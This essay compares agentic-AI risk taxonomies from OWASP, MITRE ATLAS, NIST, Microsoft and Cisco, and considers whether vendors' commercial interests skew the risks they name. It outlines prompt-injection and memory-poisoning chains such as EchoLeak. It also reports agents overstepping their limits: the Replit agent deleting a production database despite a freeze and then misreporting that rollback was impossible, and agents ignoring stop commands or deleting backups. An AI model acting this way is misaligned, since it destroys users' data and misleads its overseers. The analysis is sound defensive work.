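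| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False information in the agent's memory or working context steers its later behaviour | Text planted in the long-term memory of Google's Gemini distorts its answers weeks later |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Attackers forge, alter or replay messages between agents | An attacker registers a fake agent with a copied description and intercepts privileged instructions |
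| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault or malicious event spreads through connected agents | A detection agent mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, and other agents shut down the network |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Attackers take advantage of people's excessive trust in what an agent tells them | A finance worker approves a fraudulent payment because the agent states that it has verified the policy requirements |
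| ASI10 Rogue Agents | A compromised or misaligned agent departs from its purpose and becomes an insider threat | Replit's agent deletes a production database |

The list took more than a year of research and review. The project published an early draft, received thousands of comments and revised the text. It consulted cyber agencies, banks, an aircraft maker and technology companies. A review board with members from NIST, the Alan Turing Institute and several vendors then provided further oversight. One member was lead author on Microsoft's taxonomy. OWASP (2025) credits over 100 researchers, practitioners and companies, while Sotiropoulos and colleagues write of hundreds of contributors. The two figures may cover different kinds of participation.

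Both announcements contain much more detail about who took part than about how the ten risks were chosen. Neither reports a scoring rule, a vote or a list of rejected candidates, so outsiders can't tell why cascading failures received a heading but exhaustion of computing resources, which the threat catalogue includes, did not. Outsiders did have a chance to object to the public draft.

The evidence behind the ten categories is uneven. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that "These are not theoretical risks", and they name an event for six of the ten: EchoLeak for goal hijacking, the Replit deletion for rogue agents, and incidents or exploits involving Amazon Q, GitHub's MCP tools, Auto-GPT and Gemini. EchoLeak had no known victim, though. For the other four (identity abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures and misplaced trust), they describe the danger without naming a case,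 and Sotiropoulos's slides illustrate it with generic scenarios. These four may well belong on the list as warnings, but the list mixes risks that have already caused harm with ones its compilers expect.

Rogue agents is the hardest category to define. Sotiropoulos's one-sentence definition refers to "compromised or malicious agents", which suggests an attacker. The longer explanation adds "behavioural drift", which can happen without an attacker, and the example given is the Replit deletion. Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite that deletion as a case of "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". The agent certainly acted without permission, but the claim of concealment is weaker because the agent's false statement that a rollback was impossible could have been an ordinary error.

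An accident like the Replit deletion could also be classified as tool misuse, so two careful analysts could file it under different codes. TechRepublic's summary of the list, *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, includes ambiguous prompts and excessive privileges among the causes of tool misuse, and neither requires an attacker.

OWASP's codes have been more stable than the names attached to them. Its press release, issued the day after publication, calls ASI01 "Agent Behavior Hijacking", and Sotiropoulos's slides use both "injection" and "poisoning" in the name of ASI06. A company that records its results by OWASP code can ignore these differences. Cisco's codes are less stable, because its 2026 revision gave some existing codes new meanings.

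Sotiropoulos also suggests which entries matter most for each kind of agent. For an assistant built into office software, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, he picks out goal hijacking, memory poisoning and misplaced trust, and rates the complexity of the risk as low. For networks of agents run by different organisations, he rates the complexity as critical and picks out communication between agents, cascading failures, the supply chain, identity abuse and rogue agents. This is useful because a single ranking cannot suit both. The low rating is debatable, though, because EchoLeak affected Copilot.

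### OWASP's severity scores

OWASP's third list belongs to a project called AIVSS, which scores how severe a weakness in an agent is. Its version 0.8 also names ten core risks, but they are not the same ten. In descending order of severity, as experts assessed it, they are:

1. Tool misuse
2. Access control violation
3. Cascading failures
4. Orchestration and multi-agent exploitation
5. Identity impersonation
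6. Memory and context manipulation
7. Insecure interaction with critical systems
8. Supply chain and dependency risk
9. Untraceability
10. Goal and instruction manipulation

The method starts from CVSS, the standard system for rating the severity of software flaws. It then accounts for how serious the threat is, any existing safeguards, and ten factors that increase the danger when the software is an agent. OWASP cautions about the difference between ordinal and interval scales. On an ordinal scale, a rating of two is worse than one but not necessarily twice as bad, so arithmetic on such ratings can make a score look more precise than it is.

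Goal manipulation comes last here, although goal hijacking comes first in the Top 10. The two lists don't strictly contradict each other, because Sotiropoulos and colleagues do not describe their numbering as a ranking by severity. Still, managers would probably fund different work depending on which list they read. The lists may differ partly because experts attribute the same incident to different causes. When an injected instruction makes an agent delete files, one expert may see a manipulated goal and another a misused tool. The AIVSS document states that its categories overlap in this way, and it intentionally repeats some material in several entries.

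The two lists also classify similar accidents differently. The AIVSS entry on tool misuse includes a trading agent that misreads an instruction, makes unauthorised high-risk trades and ignores commands to stop. It also cites a news report about a Google coding tool that deleted an entire drive. The Top 10 classifies the Replit deletion, a very similar event, under rogue agents. An organisation counting its incidents under each scheme would therefore get different figures for tool misuse, even though both schemes come from OWASP.

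OWASP tries to manage this with crosswalks. The AIVSS document contains one to the Top 10, and a separate one links it to AIUC-1, the standard for evaluating agents that Cisco and Enkrypt AI also refer to. Sotiropoulos lists MITRE ATLAS and NIST's cybersecurity framework among the mappings still to come. These tables help, but each one needs updating whenever either of the documents it connects changes.

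### How MITRE ATLAS works

ATLAS stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. MITRE and Microsoft started it in 2020 under another name. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its widely used knowledge base of attacks on ordinary computer systems. ATLAS has four main kinds of entry.

Tactics are the attacker's aims, and they form the columns of the matrix. Most of them come from ATT&CK, but two are specific to AI. The first is gaining access to a model, which ranges from sending it queries to holding a full copy. The second is preparing an attack on the model, for instance by training a substitute to practise on.

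A technique is a method of achieving a tactic, and many techniques have sub-techniques. In September 2025, an ATLAS release added techniques and sub-techniques for agents, which together can describe an attack from start to finish. For example, an intruder might find out which events trigger an agent ("Activation Triggers"), plant instructions in its memory ("AI Agent Context Poisoning") and then make it send out data through one of its own tools ("Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation"). Defenders have a chance to notice or block the attack at each step.

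A mitigation is a security measure or type of technology that can stop a technique from working. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes several, including detailed logs of how people and programs use a model and an inventory of an AI system's components.

A case study reconstructs one attack and matches its steps to techniques. One of the case studies Colter and colleagues added is about Ray, software for running AI workloads across many computers. Ray's job-submission interface did not check whether users were authorised, and security scans missed the problem because people disagreed about whether it was a flaw or a feature. Unknown attackers used it for seven months to steal information and computing power, at an estimated cost of almost $1 billion. Colter and colleagues state that the case studies also include realistic red-team exercises,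 so CyberDefenders slightly overstates when it describes them as real attacks and "not hypotheticals". The number of case studies is therefore higher than the number of crimes they record.

### How an entry gets into ATLAS

Anyone can propose a technique, mitigation or case study for ATLAS. The website automatically checks the format of uploaded case studies, according to MITRE's notes on the ATLAS data, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces. Organisations can also report incidents through a portal that MITRE launched in 2024, where trusted contributors exchange anonymised details.

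Case studies often lead to new techniques. While working on the 2024 cases, Colter and colleagues added "Publish Hallucinated Entities", in which an attacker notices that a model keeps inventing the name of something, such as a software package, and publishes a malicious version under that name. Members of a MITRE research programme, including security vendors and users of AI such as banks and a hospital company, also supply material. The bank Standard Chartered, for example, helped identify the danger that attackers could remove the safety training from models whose inner workings they can edit.

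ATLAS has a lower standard of evidence than ATT&CK. MITRE adds a technique to ATT&CK only if somebody has observed it in a real operation, but ATLAS also accepts techniques that have only worked in research. Accepting research results partly answers Cisco's complaint that ATLAS relies on documented attacks instead of anticipating new ones, although ATLAS still requires documentation. Since 2025, each ATLAS technique has had a label showing how strong the evidence for it is.

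MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies in the September 2025 release of ATLAS. According to CyberDefenders, the May 2026 release had 16 tactics, 57 case studies and about 101 techniques, or about 170 when sub-techniques are included. EC-Council, a training company, reports the combined figure as "170 techniques", along with 35 mitigations. Techniques and sub-techniques together grew by about half, from 112 to about 170. Comparing EC-Council's 170 with the 66 techniques of 2025 would wrongly suggest growth of more than 150%, because only the later figure includes sub-techniques.

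Much of that growth came from MITRE's work with the members of its research programme. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that the latest phase added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. They also report that ATLAS now has monthly releases and a procedure for responding rapidly to major events.

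MITRE used that procedure for OpenClaw, which became popular in January 2026. Sundar (2026) announced the results on 9 February in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*. The investigators matched the incidents to ATLAS techniques, drew the sequence of each attack, and looked for chokepoints, the techniques attackers rely on so heavily that blocking them would disrupt many attacks. Microsoft's revised taxonomy, which also responded to OpenClaw, appeared four months later. The timings are not quite comparable, because an incident report is quicker to produce than a new edition of a taxonomy, but MITRE's report shows that a public body can react within weeks of a product becoming popular.

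### NIST's attack taxonomy and its request for information

NIST's taxonomy covers attacks on machine learning in general, though people often name it with OWASP and MITRE as a third source of agent risks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2), whose current edition appeared in 2025, classifies attacks on systems that learn from data, and the defences against them. It organises the attacks by the type of system, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It includes tricking an image classifier as well as indirect prompt injection, and agents are one of many settings in which such attacks occur. It does not cover harm that an agent causes without any attacker, such as deleting a database.

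NIST's January 2026 request for information referred respondents to six NIST publications, none of which is a list of agent risks. One is AI 100-2, and the other five cover risk management, generative AI, the misuse of powerful models, secure software development and general security controls.

NIST's request for information comes closer to a taxonomy, because it divides the new security risks of agents into three groups. In the first, an attacker interferes with a model's training or feeds it hostile material while it is in use. The second covers models with a deliberately hidden backdoor, a concealed way to trigger bad behaviour. The third is the risk that a model nobody has tampered with still damages security, for example through specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal wording of a task while defeating its purpose. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing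 AI Agent Systems* describes this third group as harm "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". NIST asked about these failures eight months before Cisco's taxonomy included an objective for them.

NIST limited the third group to threats to confidentiality, availability or integrity, the three traditional concerns of computer security. That includes deleting a database, which makes its data unavailable, but probably not allocating shifts unfairly, as the agent does in Microsoft's example.

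The questions covered threats, security practices, ways of assessing an agent's security, the environments in which agents operate, and priorities for research and government. Several were practical, such as how far anyone had got with undoing an agent's unwanted actions, a problem Jason Lemkin faced after the Replit deletion. NIST accepted comments until 9 March.

Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) reported the results in May as NIST AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*. Respondents widely agreed that agents bring new kinds of security threat, that worries about security are holding back adoption, and that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need to be adapted. They wanted the government to give guidance on implementation, help organisations share information and promote standards.

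AI 800-5 summarizes the opinions of people who chose to respond. A firm that sells agent security has a reason to tell the government that agents are dangerous and that buyers are nervous. Its answers could still be right, and a bank that hesitates to use agents may give the same answers without that motive. But agreement among respondents does not measure how often agents fail or which failures cost the most, so AI 800-5 cannot replace a ranked list.

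### NIST's work on standards and controls

NIST has said that the responses will inform voluntary guidelines and best practices for agent security. At a workshop in January 2026, NIST (2026) had two other relevant projects on the agenda. One, on agent identities, concerns how a system can establish which agent is acting and on whose authority, which bears directly on what OWASP calls identity and privilege abuse. The other is a series of control overlays for AI systems, which select the relevant controls from the general catalogue in Special Publication 800-53 and explain how to apply them to AI. Participants also discussed a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI.

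Overlays could eventually be more useful to auditors than any of the lists of risks, because an auditor can check whether a control is in place. For a risk such as "agent goal hijacking", a control might require that a person approve every payment above a certain amount. But somebody still has to decide which risks are worth the expense of controlling, so overlays don't remove the need for a good taxonomy.

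### The costs of consensus

The usual objection to public taxonomies is that committees are slow, which is truer of some than of others. ATLAS has monthly releases. OWASP needed more than a year for its Top 10, although it published the threat catalogue in the meantime. NIST published its questions in January and a summary of the answers in May, and the guidelines are still to come. OpenClaw also became popular in January, and MITRE had already investigated attacks on it by the time NIST's summary appeared. NIST is slow partly because its procedures give everyone the chance to comment, and organisations that want advice on a new product will have to look elsewhere first.

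Broad agreement also tends to produce broad categories. The AIVSS entry on tool misuse contains 15 key risks, including tools that imitate legitimate ones, agents that misread a tool's output, missing records of tool use, and the lack of an emergency stop. These problems have different causes, and different teams would fix them. An engineer learns very little from a test report that lists only "tool misuse" as the vulnerability. Cisco's argument for subtechniques is most convincing here, and ATLAS shows that a shared public taxonomy can also have finer levels if its maintainers are willing to keep them up to date.

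The last drawback is vague wording. OWASP's AIVSS document says that industry, standards bodies and researchers have no accepted definition of agentic AI, and adopts one that it calls "intentionally functional rather than exhaustive". Under this definition, agents can define and pursue their own goals. NIST's definition requires only a generative model and software that gives it tools for taking a range of actions. A coding assistant that carries out a fixed task with a few tools clearly meets NIST's definition but may not meet OWASP's. Both definitions are reasonable, and looser language probably made it easier for many contributors to agree. But people who apply the lists have to decide for themselves which of their systems count as agents before they can start looking for risks.

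## The case that commercial interest distorts which risks are named

Sceptics of vendor taxonomies argue that commercial interest can skew a list of risks even if vendors are honest and every risk on it is real. Buyers cannot easily tell whether a security product works, so they look for some other reason to spend money on it. A named risk gives them one, because a manager can enter it in a risk register, request a budget for it and ask suppliers what they offer against it. The firm that named the risk gains most if its own product treats it. Firms can therefore skew a list by studying, naming and subdividing the risks they can treat and spending less time on the rest.

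Aim Labs' handling of EchoLeak fits this pattern, but one case is weak evidence. The general argument applies ideas from two older fields to AI agents: the economics of markets where buyers cannot observe quality, and research on what security firms publish about hackers and spies.

### Why buyers depend on the seller's diagnosis

The economic theory starts with *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which describes a used-car market in which sellers know how good their cars are and buyers do not. Buyers therefore offer a price based on average quality. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average quality of the cars on sale falls and buyers offer still less. In one version of the model, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, owners sell any car whose quality is below the price p, and buyers value each car at one and a half times its quality. The cars on sale then have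 an average quality of p/2 and are worth an average of 3p/4 to a buyer. Because this is less than p, nobody buys at any price, even though every car is worth more to buyers than to its owner.

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, used this model to explain why bad security products tend to drive out good ones. He adds that managers often buy products they know to be poor from big-name suppliers, since this makes them less likely to lose their jobs when something goes wrong. He also criticises the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, because the seller pays for the evaluation and can shop around for the most lenient evaluator. According to Anderson and Moore, some schemes are so badly run that "approved" products are less secure than random ones. A vendor that rates itself against its own taxonomy,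 as Cisco did in its comparison of frameworks, doesn't need an outside evaluator at all.

Security is closer to what economists call a credence good than to a used car, whose buyer soon finds out if it is a lemon. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term. Someone who goes to a garage or a doctor doesn't know what treatment is necessary and relies on the seller to diagnose the problem. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes three ways sellers can exploit this: selling more treatment than the customer needs, selling too little to solve the problem, and charging for work they never did. A security firm that publishes a taxonomy is likewise diagnosing a problem, and it often sells the treatment too.

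Research on medicine suggests that a commercial interest can influence a diagnosis. Dulleck and colleagues cite a study of Japan, where doctors often sell the drugs they prescribe. It found that prescriptions responded to the profit on each drug, after allowing for the patients' health. They also cite a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. This gap could have other causes, but we would expect it if informed customers are harder to oversell to.

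*The Market for Silver Bullets* (Grigg, 2008) argues that security firms, like their customers, can't tell whether their products work. The owner of a burglar alarm can check that it beeps, but neither the owner nor the manufacturer can check that it will stop a burglar, because real burglars adapt to whatever they find. Grigg concludes that buyers mainly want protection from blame. They buy what similar companies buy, call the result "best practice", and rarely drop anything from it. On this account, naming a risk sells products even if nobody knows how serious the risk is, because a manager who ignored a well-known risk would look negligent after an accident.

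The evidence that buyers lack information is stronger than the evidence that sellers have it. *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Strada and Cimato, 2025) points out that successful prevention leaves nothing to observe, and cites a survey in which 71% of security professionals had difficulty measuring the return on their threat intelligence (what they know about attackers and their methods). Financial Cryptography's blog post *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) quotes research that Microsoft and the security company RSA commissioned from Forrester. Nearly all the companies studied rated their security controls as equally effective, even though the number and cost of their incidents varied widely.

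### An earlier dispute over a security list

Critics have made a similar argument about the CIS Controls, a list of 20 recommended security safeguards that the Center for Internet Security and the SANS Institute developed and promoted. Groš (2019), in *A Critical View on CIS Controls*, reports that Ben Tomhave complained in a 2011 blog post that the list served to sell products and even favoured specific vendors.

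Groš did not test that accusation. He looked for a public record of how the organisations had chosen the controls and found only a page on the SANS website. It described discussions among many prestigious participants and a public consultation that drew over 50 comments, but Groš found no working papers that would let an outsider check the choices. He calls this an appeal to authority. Nobody can rule out bias without such a record, though its absence doesn't prove bias. Most vendor taxonomies and OWASP's Top 10 have the same problem.

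### What security firms reported from 2009 to 2018

The best measurements of commercial bias come from threat reports, free publications in which security firms describe hacking operations they have investigated. *A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2020) argues that these reports are mainly advertisements for the protection and private subscriber reports that the firms sell. It quotes a researcher then at Kaspersky, a large security firm, who called the intended result a "PR-coup".

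If commercial interest affects which risks security firms name, they would be expected to favour publicising attacks on potential customers. Charities, activists and journalists have little money for security, so attacks on them would receive less coverage. Maschmeyer and colleagues drew on public statements, earlier research and an interview with one researcher at a prominent firm, and found that an operation is more worth publicising if the technique is unusual, the victim is prominent and the attacker is notorious.

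One study collected 700 public reports on targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018, of which commercial firms wrote 629 and independent research centres wrote 71. Of the 629 commercial reports, 82 (13%) discussed a threat to civil society. Such a threat was the main subject of 22 reports (4%), received secondary attention in 30 and was mentioned in passing in another 30.

The gap was wider for commercial spyware, which private companies sell to governments. Eight of the 629 reports tracked its use against particular targets, and two of those mentioned civil society. Over the same period, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that spyware infrastructure spread from 12 countries in 2012 to 51 in 2018. It documented the use of spyware against civil society in 22 of those countries.

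Commercial and independent reports also differed in where they found victims. Apart from three operations in Egypt, the commercial reports recorded no attacks on civil society in Africa or South America. The independent centres, which published about a ninth as many reports, recorded twelve cases in five African countries and six cases in Mexico, Ecuador, Brazil and Paraguay.

The suspected attackers differed too. Commercial reports linked attacks on civil society to a state in 40 cases, and in 35 of these the state was China, Russia or Iran. The independent centres linked six campaigns to those three countries and eleven to others, including Ethiopia, Mexico and Saudi Arabia. Most security firms are based in North America, and Maschmeyer and colleagues had predicted that these firms would concentrate on the states their customers already regarded as enemies.

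These differences do not show how large the bias is. Nobody knows what share of all attacks is aimed at civil society, so 13% could in principle be about right. The study's test was also easy to pass, since the prediction would have been refuted outright only if most reports had been about civil society. Maschmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the independent centres are themselves biased towards civil society, and that counting reports cannot show why firms left something out. Ronald Deibert, a co-author, directs Citizen Lab, so the study partly compares commercial firms with his own organisation. But the comparison does show that there were many attacks the firms did not cover.

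### Three campaigns against civil society

To understand the reasons better, Maschmeyer and colleagues examined three campaigns that Citizen Lab had investigated. In one, hackers stole a journalist's emails and leaked them with false material mixed in. The evidence pointed to APT28, a group linked to Russian military intelligence. Fifty-seven commercial reports discussed this group, but only 15 mentioned civil society and only two made it a priority. Yet civil society accounted for 21% of the targets in the associated phishing campaign, behind only governments. SecureWorks, itself a commercial firm, had found 36% in another APT28 campaign. The share of targets isn't directly comparable with the share of reports, but someone who read only the commercial reports would probably have underestimated how often APT28 attacked activists and journalists.

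Another campaign targeted Tibetan activists with simple phishing emails, on an estimated budget of about $1,000. Citizen Lab reported on it, but no commercial firm did. Six months later, the commercial firm Recorded Future published a report on the same attacker, whose methods had by then become more sophisticated. This fits the prediction that firms prefer technically interesting attacks, but it also shows that they sometimes report attacks on poor victims.

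The last case is the most revealing because the firms had relevant evidence available. Five commercial reports covered a group called Tropic Trooper, and none mentioned that it attacked civil society. One, by the accountancy firm PwC, cited Citizen Lab's earlier research on the group but suggested corporate espionage as the likely motive. Another, by the security firm Trend Micro, listed a web domain that obviously referred to Tibetan news among its technical traces but did not discuss what it implied. Maschmeyer and colleagues concede that this is not conclusive, since an analyst might have overlooked one entry in a long list.

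### Later research on threat reports

Later research suggests that commercial interest may not fully explain the pattern. *The rise of responsible behavior* (Yoffe, Matania and Sommer, 2025) examined Western security firms' reports on Western attackers between 2010 and 2022, and found that both the number and the depth of these reports declined. The paper attributes the decline to firms giving more weight to geopolitical considerations, including their own countries' national security, whereas business considerations had driven the earlier reports. A firm may therefore stay silent about a threat for political reasons, even when a report on it would attract publicity.

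In *The CTI Echo Chamber* (2026), Suarez-Roman, Marciori and colleagues used a language model to extract data from 13,308 threat reports published over two decades. They measured the overlap between two publishers by dividing the number of items both had reported by the number of distinct items either had reported. The average overlap was 1.3% across all publishers and 23.4% among the 30 largest. The ten largest together covered about 75% of the combinations of country and industry under attack, but only 31% of the known attackers.

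The 1.3% figure is low partly because most of the 1,626 publishers were small, and two firms that each describe a handful of attackers will rarely choose the same ones. The sample also counts government agencies and news sites as "vendors". The figure for the 30 largest is more informative, and it still means that a customer who relies on one big firm learns about only some of the attackers.

Suarez-Roman and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to what each firm can see from its own sources and region. They did not test whether firms favour threats that help them sell. They also note that their larger dataset does not match the decline in reporting that Yoffe and colleagues found.

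### How defenders of vendors can reply

Vendors' defenders can argue that reputation keeps firms honest. Akerlof himself observed that a brand name lets customers retaliate against disappointing quality by no longer buying from the brand. A security firm that keeps raising false alarms should eventually lose business.

This works less well for credence goods, because customers may never learn that an alarm was false. If a company buys protection against a risk and nothing happens, the product may have worked or the risk may have been negligible. Dulleck and colleagues tested four remedies in a laboratory market with 936 participants: requiring sellers to provide a sufficient treatment (liability), letting buyers verify which treatment they had received, letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds (reputation), and having sellers compete. Liability made a large difference. Reputation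 had little influence, and competition lowered prices but did not make the market more efficient unless sellers were also liable. The theoretical model in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) likewise has no equilibrium without fraud.

Outsiders can read and criticise security taxonomies, just as Simon Willison criticised Aim's account of EchoLeak. This difference from the laboratory counts in vendors' favour. But outsiders can challenge a doubtful entry more easily than they can notice a missing one, and publishing an incomplete taxonomy does not normally make a firm liable for what it left out.

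Another reply is that paying customers face different threats. A bank has little use for a report on spyware against dissidents, and a firm that protects banks will learn mostly about attacks on banks. The findings of Suarez-Roman and colleagues fit this explanation well. On this account, firms do not intend to mislead, but their lists of risks are still skewed, because what a firm sees depends partly on who can afford to hire it. A bank can reasonably rely on such a list, but a legislator would be wrong to treat it as a description of all the risks to society.

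Maschmeyer and colleagues accuse firms of "failures of omission rather than commission", and nothing in their study suggests that the attacks in the commercial reports were invented. Readers who accept this criticism should still take the risks listed in a vendor taxonomy seriously, but should not assume that an unlisted risk is unimportant.

### What the argument predicts for agent taxonomies

If commercial interest distorts agent taxonomies, a firm's products should predict which risks it stresses. A company that sells prompt filters should say more about prompt injection, and one that manages passwords and permissions should say more about stolen credentials. Good measures of emphasis are how finely a firm divides each category, which risks it puts first, and which it features in announcements. Whether a risk appears at all is a poor measure, because most taxonomies aim to be complete.

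A match between a vendor's products and the risks it names would not be enough to show commercial bias. A company that filters prompts also sees more malicious prompts than anyone else, so it might emphasize them because of that experience. Timing could help separate the two explanations. Commercial interest is the more likely cause if a category appears or expands when a firm launches or acquires a product, without any new attacks or test results. Experience is more likely if the change follows a wave of incidents and the firm sells nothing to address them.

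If commercial interest distorts vendors' taxonomies, we would also expect them to give less space than tests and incidents justify to risks that vendors have little commercial reason to address. A firm whose product detects attackers has little to offer against an agent that deletes a database by mistake. Some of the best remedies are cheap or free, such as keeping backups, giving the agent fewer permissions or not using an agent for the task. The people an agent harms also may not be the ones who buy security products, like the employees in Microsoft's example whose scheduling agent gives them worse hours. But without an outside measure of how common a failure is, its small share of a taxonomy proves no more than the 13% of threat reports does.

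If commercial interest distorts which risks are named, we would also expect vendors to favour novelty. They would give new names to variants of known attacks, and devote more attention to ingenious techniques than to dull problems such as excessive permissions. We would expect this less from authors with nothing to sell, although academics also have reasons to present their findings as new.

If firms mostly copy one another to avoid blame, as in Grigg's account, their lists should instead look alike whatever they sell, and old entries should stay even when nobody finds evidence for them. Similar lists would be evidence against the idea that each firm promotes its own product, but the whole industry could still share a bias, such as paying too much attention to attackers and too little to accidents. Only a comparison with outside evidence could reveal such a bias.

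## Whether vendor and public taxonomies name different risks

The vendor and public taxonomies name largely the same attacks if their categories are compared by meaning rather than by label. They differ more on failures that have no attacker, but this difference is not strictly between vendors and public bodies. The Microsoft, Cisco and OWASP taxonomies have categories that cover such failures, while MITRE ATLAS and NIST's attack taxonomy, AI 100-2, do not.

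### Ten risks compared

The table compares the June 2026 version of Microsoft's taxonomy, the September 2026 version of Cisco's, OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, ATLAS and AI 100-2. "Exact" means one or more entries define essentially the same risk, whatever they call it. "Partial" means an entry covers only some of the risk, or includes it under a broader heading.

| Risk | Microsoft | Cisco | OWASP | ATLAS | NIST AI 100-2 |
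|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal hijacking | Exact | Exact | Exact (ASI01) | Partial: prompt injection | Partial: prompt injection |
| Tool misuse | Partial: MCP or plugin abuse | Exact | Exact (ASI02) | Partial: data theft through tools | Partial |
| Identity and privilege | Partial: impersonation, inflated permissions | Exact | Exact (ASI03) | Partial: identity spoofing | None |
| Supply chain | Exact | Exact | Exact (ASI04) | Exact | Partial: models and data |
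| Memory poisoning | Exact | Exact | Exact (ASI06) | Exact | Partial: knowledge bases, stored conversations |
| Trust between agents | Exact | Exact | Exact (ASI07) | Partial: spoofing, self-copying prompts | Partial: self-copying prompts |
| Visual attacks on computer-using agents | Exact | Partial: instructions in images and video | Partial (under ASI01) | Partial: prompt injection | Partial: prompt injection |
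| Excessive agency | Exact | Exact | Partial: a general principle | None | None |
| Goal drift and reward hacking | Partial | Exact | Partial (ASI10) | None | None |
| Harmful content | Partial: some harms to users | Exact | None | Partial: jailbreaks | Partial |

In 2026, Cisco announced changes only to goal hijacking, jailbreaks and autonomy failures, so its other cells follow the December 2025 list in Chang and colleagues. The marks for ATLAS and AI 100-2 draw partly on two published reviews of those documents: Chang and colleagues, and *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* by Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), a response to NIST's request for information. Reviewers can overlook an entry, so the absence of identity and privilege from AI 100-2 is less certain than the other gaps. ATLAS and AI 100-2 omit excessive agency and goal drift because both are designed to classify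 attacks.

The table's choice of rows favors Cisco. Chang and colleagues have no entry for cascading failures, which OWASP lists. They also have nothing close to OWASP's category for people's excessive trust in agents, apart from content types such as scams. Cisco's column would look much less complete if the table included those two rows. NIST would do better in a table of attacks on models themselves, such as working out whether a particular person's data was used for training.

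### The contested cells

Goal hijacking is only a partial match in ATLAS and AI 100-2 because both list the method (prompt injection) rather than the result (an agent working towards someone else's objective). The method and result usually occur together, but injected text can also make an agent leak a file while it finishes the user's task. A reader who only wants to know whether the attack is listed could reasonably mark both cells as exact.

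The same reasoning applies to attacks through the screen, for which only Microsoft has a separate entry. Cisco's closest entries are subtechniques for instructions in images, audio and video overlays. The other schemes would count tiny text that an agent reads off a web page as indirect prompt injection. Microsoft's category also includes interface elements outside the visible part of the screen, and a text filter would miss this use of layout.

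Excessive agency is a category in OWASP's older list for language-model applications but not in the agentic Top 10. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications*, a guide from a company that sells security tools to developers, explains that OWASP instead introduced a principle of "least agency", which says an agent should get only the minimum autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. A designer may find this principle more useful than an eleventh category, but someone who records incidents by code will have to classify a case of excessive agency as tool misuse, privilege abuse or rogue agents.

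OWASP's "rogue agents" category is also its nearest equivalent to goal drift and reward hacking. The definition mostly suggests an attacker, but Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the category with an agent that deletes backups to reduce costs, without anyone having attacked it. Cisco would call this reward hacking, because the agent improved one number at the expense of what its owners wanted. OWASP's category therefore includes some such failures but doesn't separate them from hostile takeovers.

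Microsoft's taxonomy has no entry for drift or reward hacking, but it partly covers them. "Misinterpretation of instructions" includes some of the same accidents, as does the 2025 scenario in which an agent deletes old database entries to make room for new ones.

The two reviews disagree most about ATLAS and trust between agents. In December 2025, Chang and colleagues gave ATLAS a "No" for multiple agents and tools. Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 frameworks and gave ATLAS the highest score for threats that exploit trust between agents. They cite techniques in which an attacker alters the metadata that other agents use to identify a sender. The disagreement may be partly due to timing. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) counts 84 techniques in the November 2025 release of ATLAS, up from 66 in September, so a review that started in the autumn could have been out of date by the time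 it appeared. ATLAS still only partly matches OWASP's category, which also includes altered and replayed messages.

Cisco rated OWASP's coverage of the supply chain as partial, but the OWASP heading includes third-party tools, prompts, models and agents, which is the whole risk as most people would define it. Cisco's list adds detail about how attackers tamper with model files. Cisco gave ATLAS a "No" for coverage of harmful content, although ATLAS has an entry for jailbreaks, which attackers commonly use to obtain such content. OWASP's agentic list does leave out harmful content, but this is a minor gap in a list about agents.

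### Classifying EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, allowed an attack in four steps. An attacker emailed hidden instructions, Copilot retrieved the email and followed the instructions, it collected private data, and the data left through a web link.

Microsoft's taxonomy classes the first two steps as cross-domain prompt injection, and an analyst using its 2026 revision could add goal hijacking. Cisco's treats the injection as a technique under the goal hijacking objective and labels the theft separately as data exfiltration. OWASP puts the whole event under ASI01, where Sotiropoulos and colleagues use it as their example. ATLAS would record a sequence of techniques, one for each stage from the injection to the theft. NIST's AI 100-2 classes the attack as an indirect prompt injection. It also sorts such attacks by what they damage, so the analyst would add that this one violated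 privacy.

All five schemes cover the same attack. They differ in how many labels they apply to it and whether the main label describes the method or the result. Analysts can label the attack without Aim's new term, "LLM scope violation".

### Classifying the Replit deletion

The Replit accident is harder to classify. The agent ignored a freeze on changes, used its access to delete a live database, and then wrongly said that a rollback was impossible.

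The deletion best fits excessive agency in Microsoft's taxonomy, although misinterpretation of instructions is possible if the model failed to connect the freeze with the command it was about to run. Cisco also chose excessive agency, reasoning that the agent exceeded its authority and ignored a stop condition. The false statement about the rollback would need another label, most naturally hallucination, which Cisco lists under harmful content. Sotiropoulos and colleagues chose rogue agents, though tool misuse is also defensible.

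ATLAS and AI 100-2 don't cover the accident because it involved no attacker, although NIST asked about such failures in its request for information.

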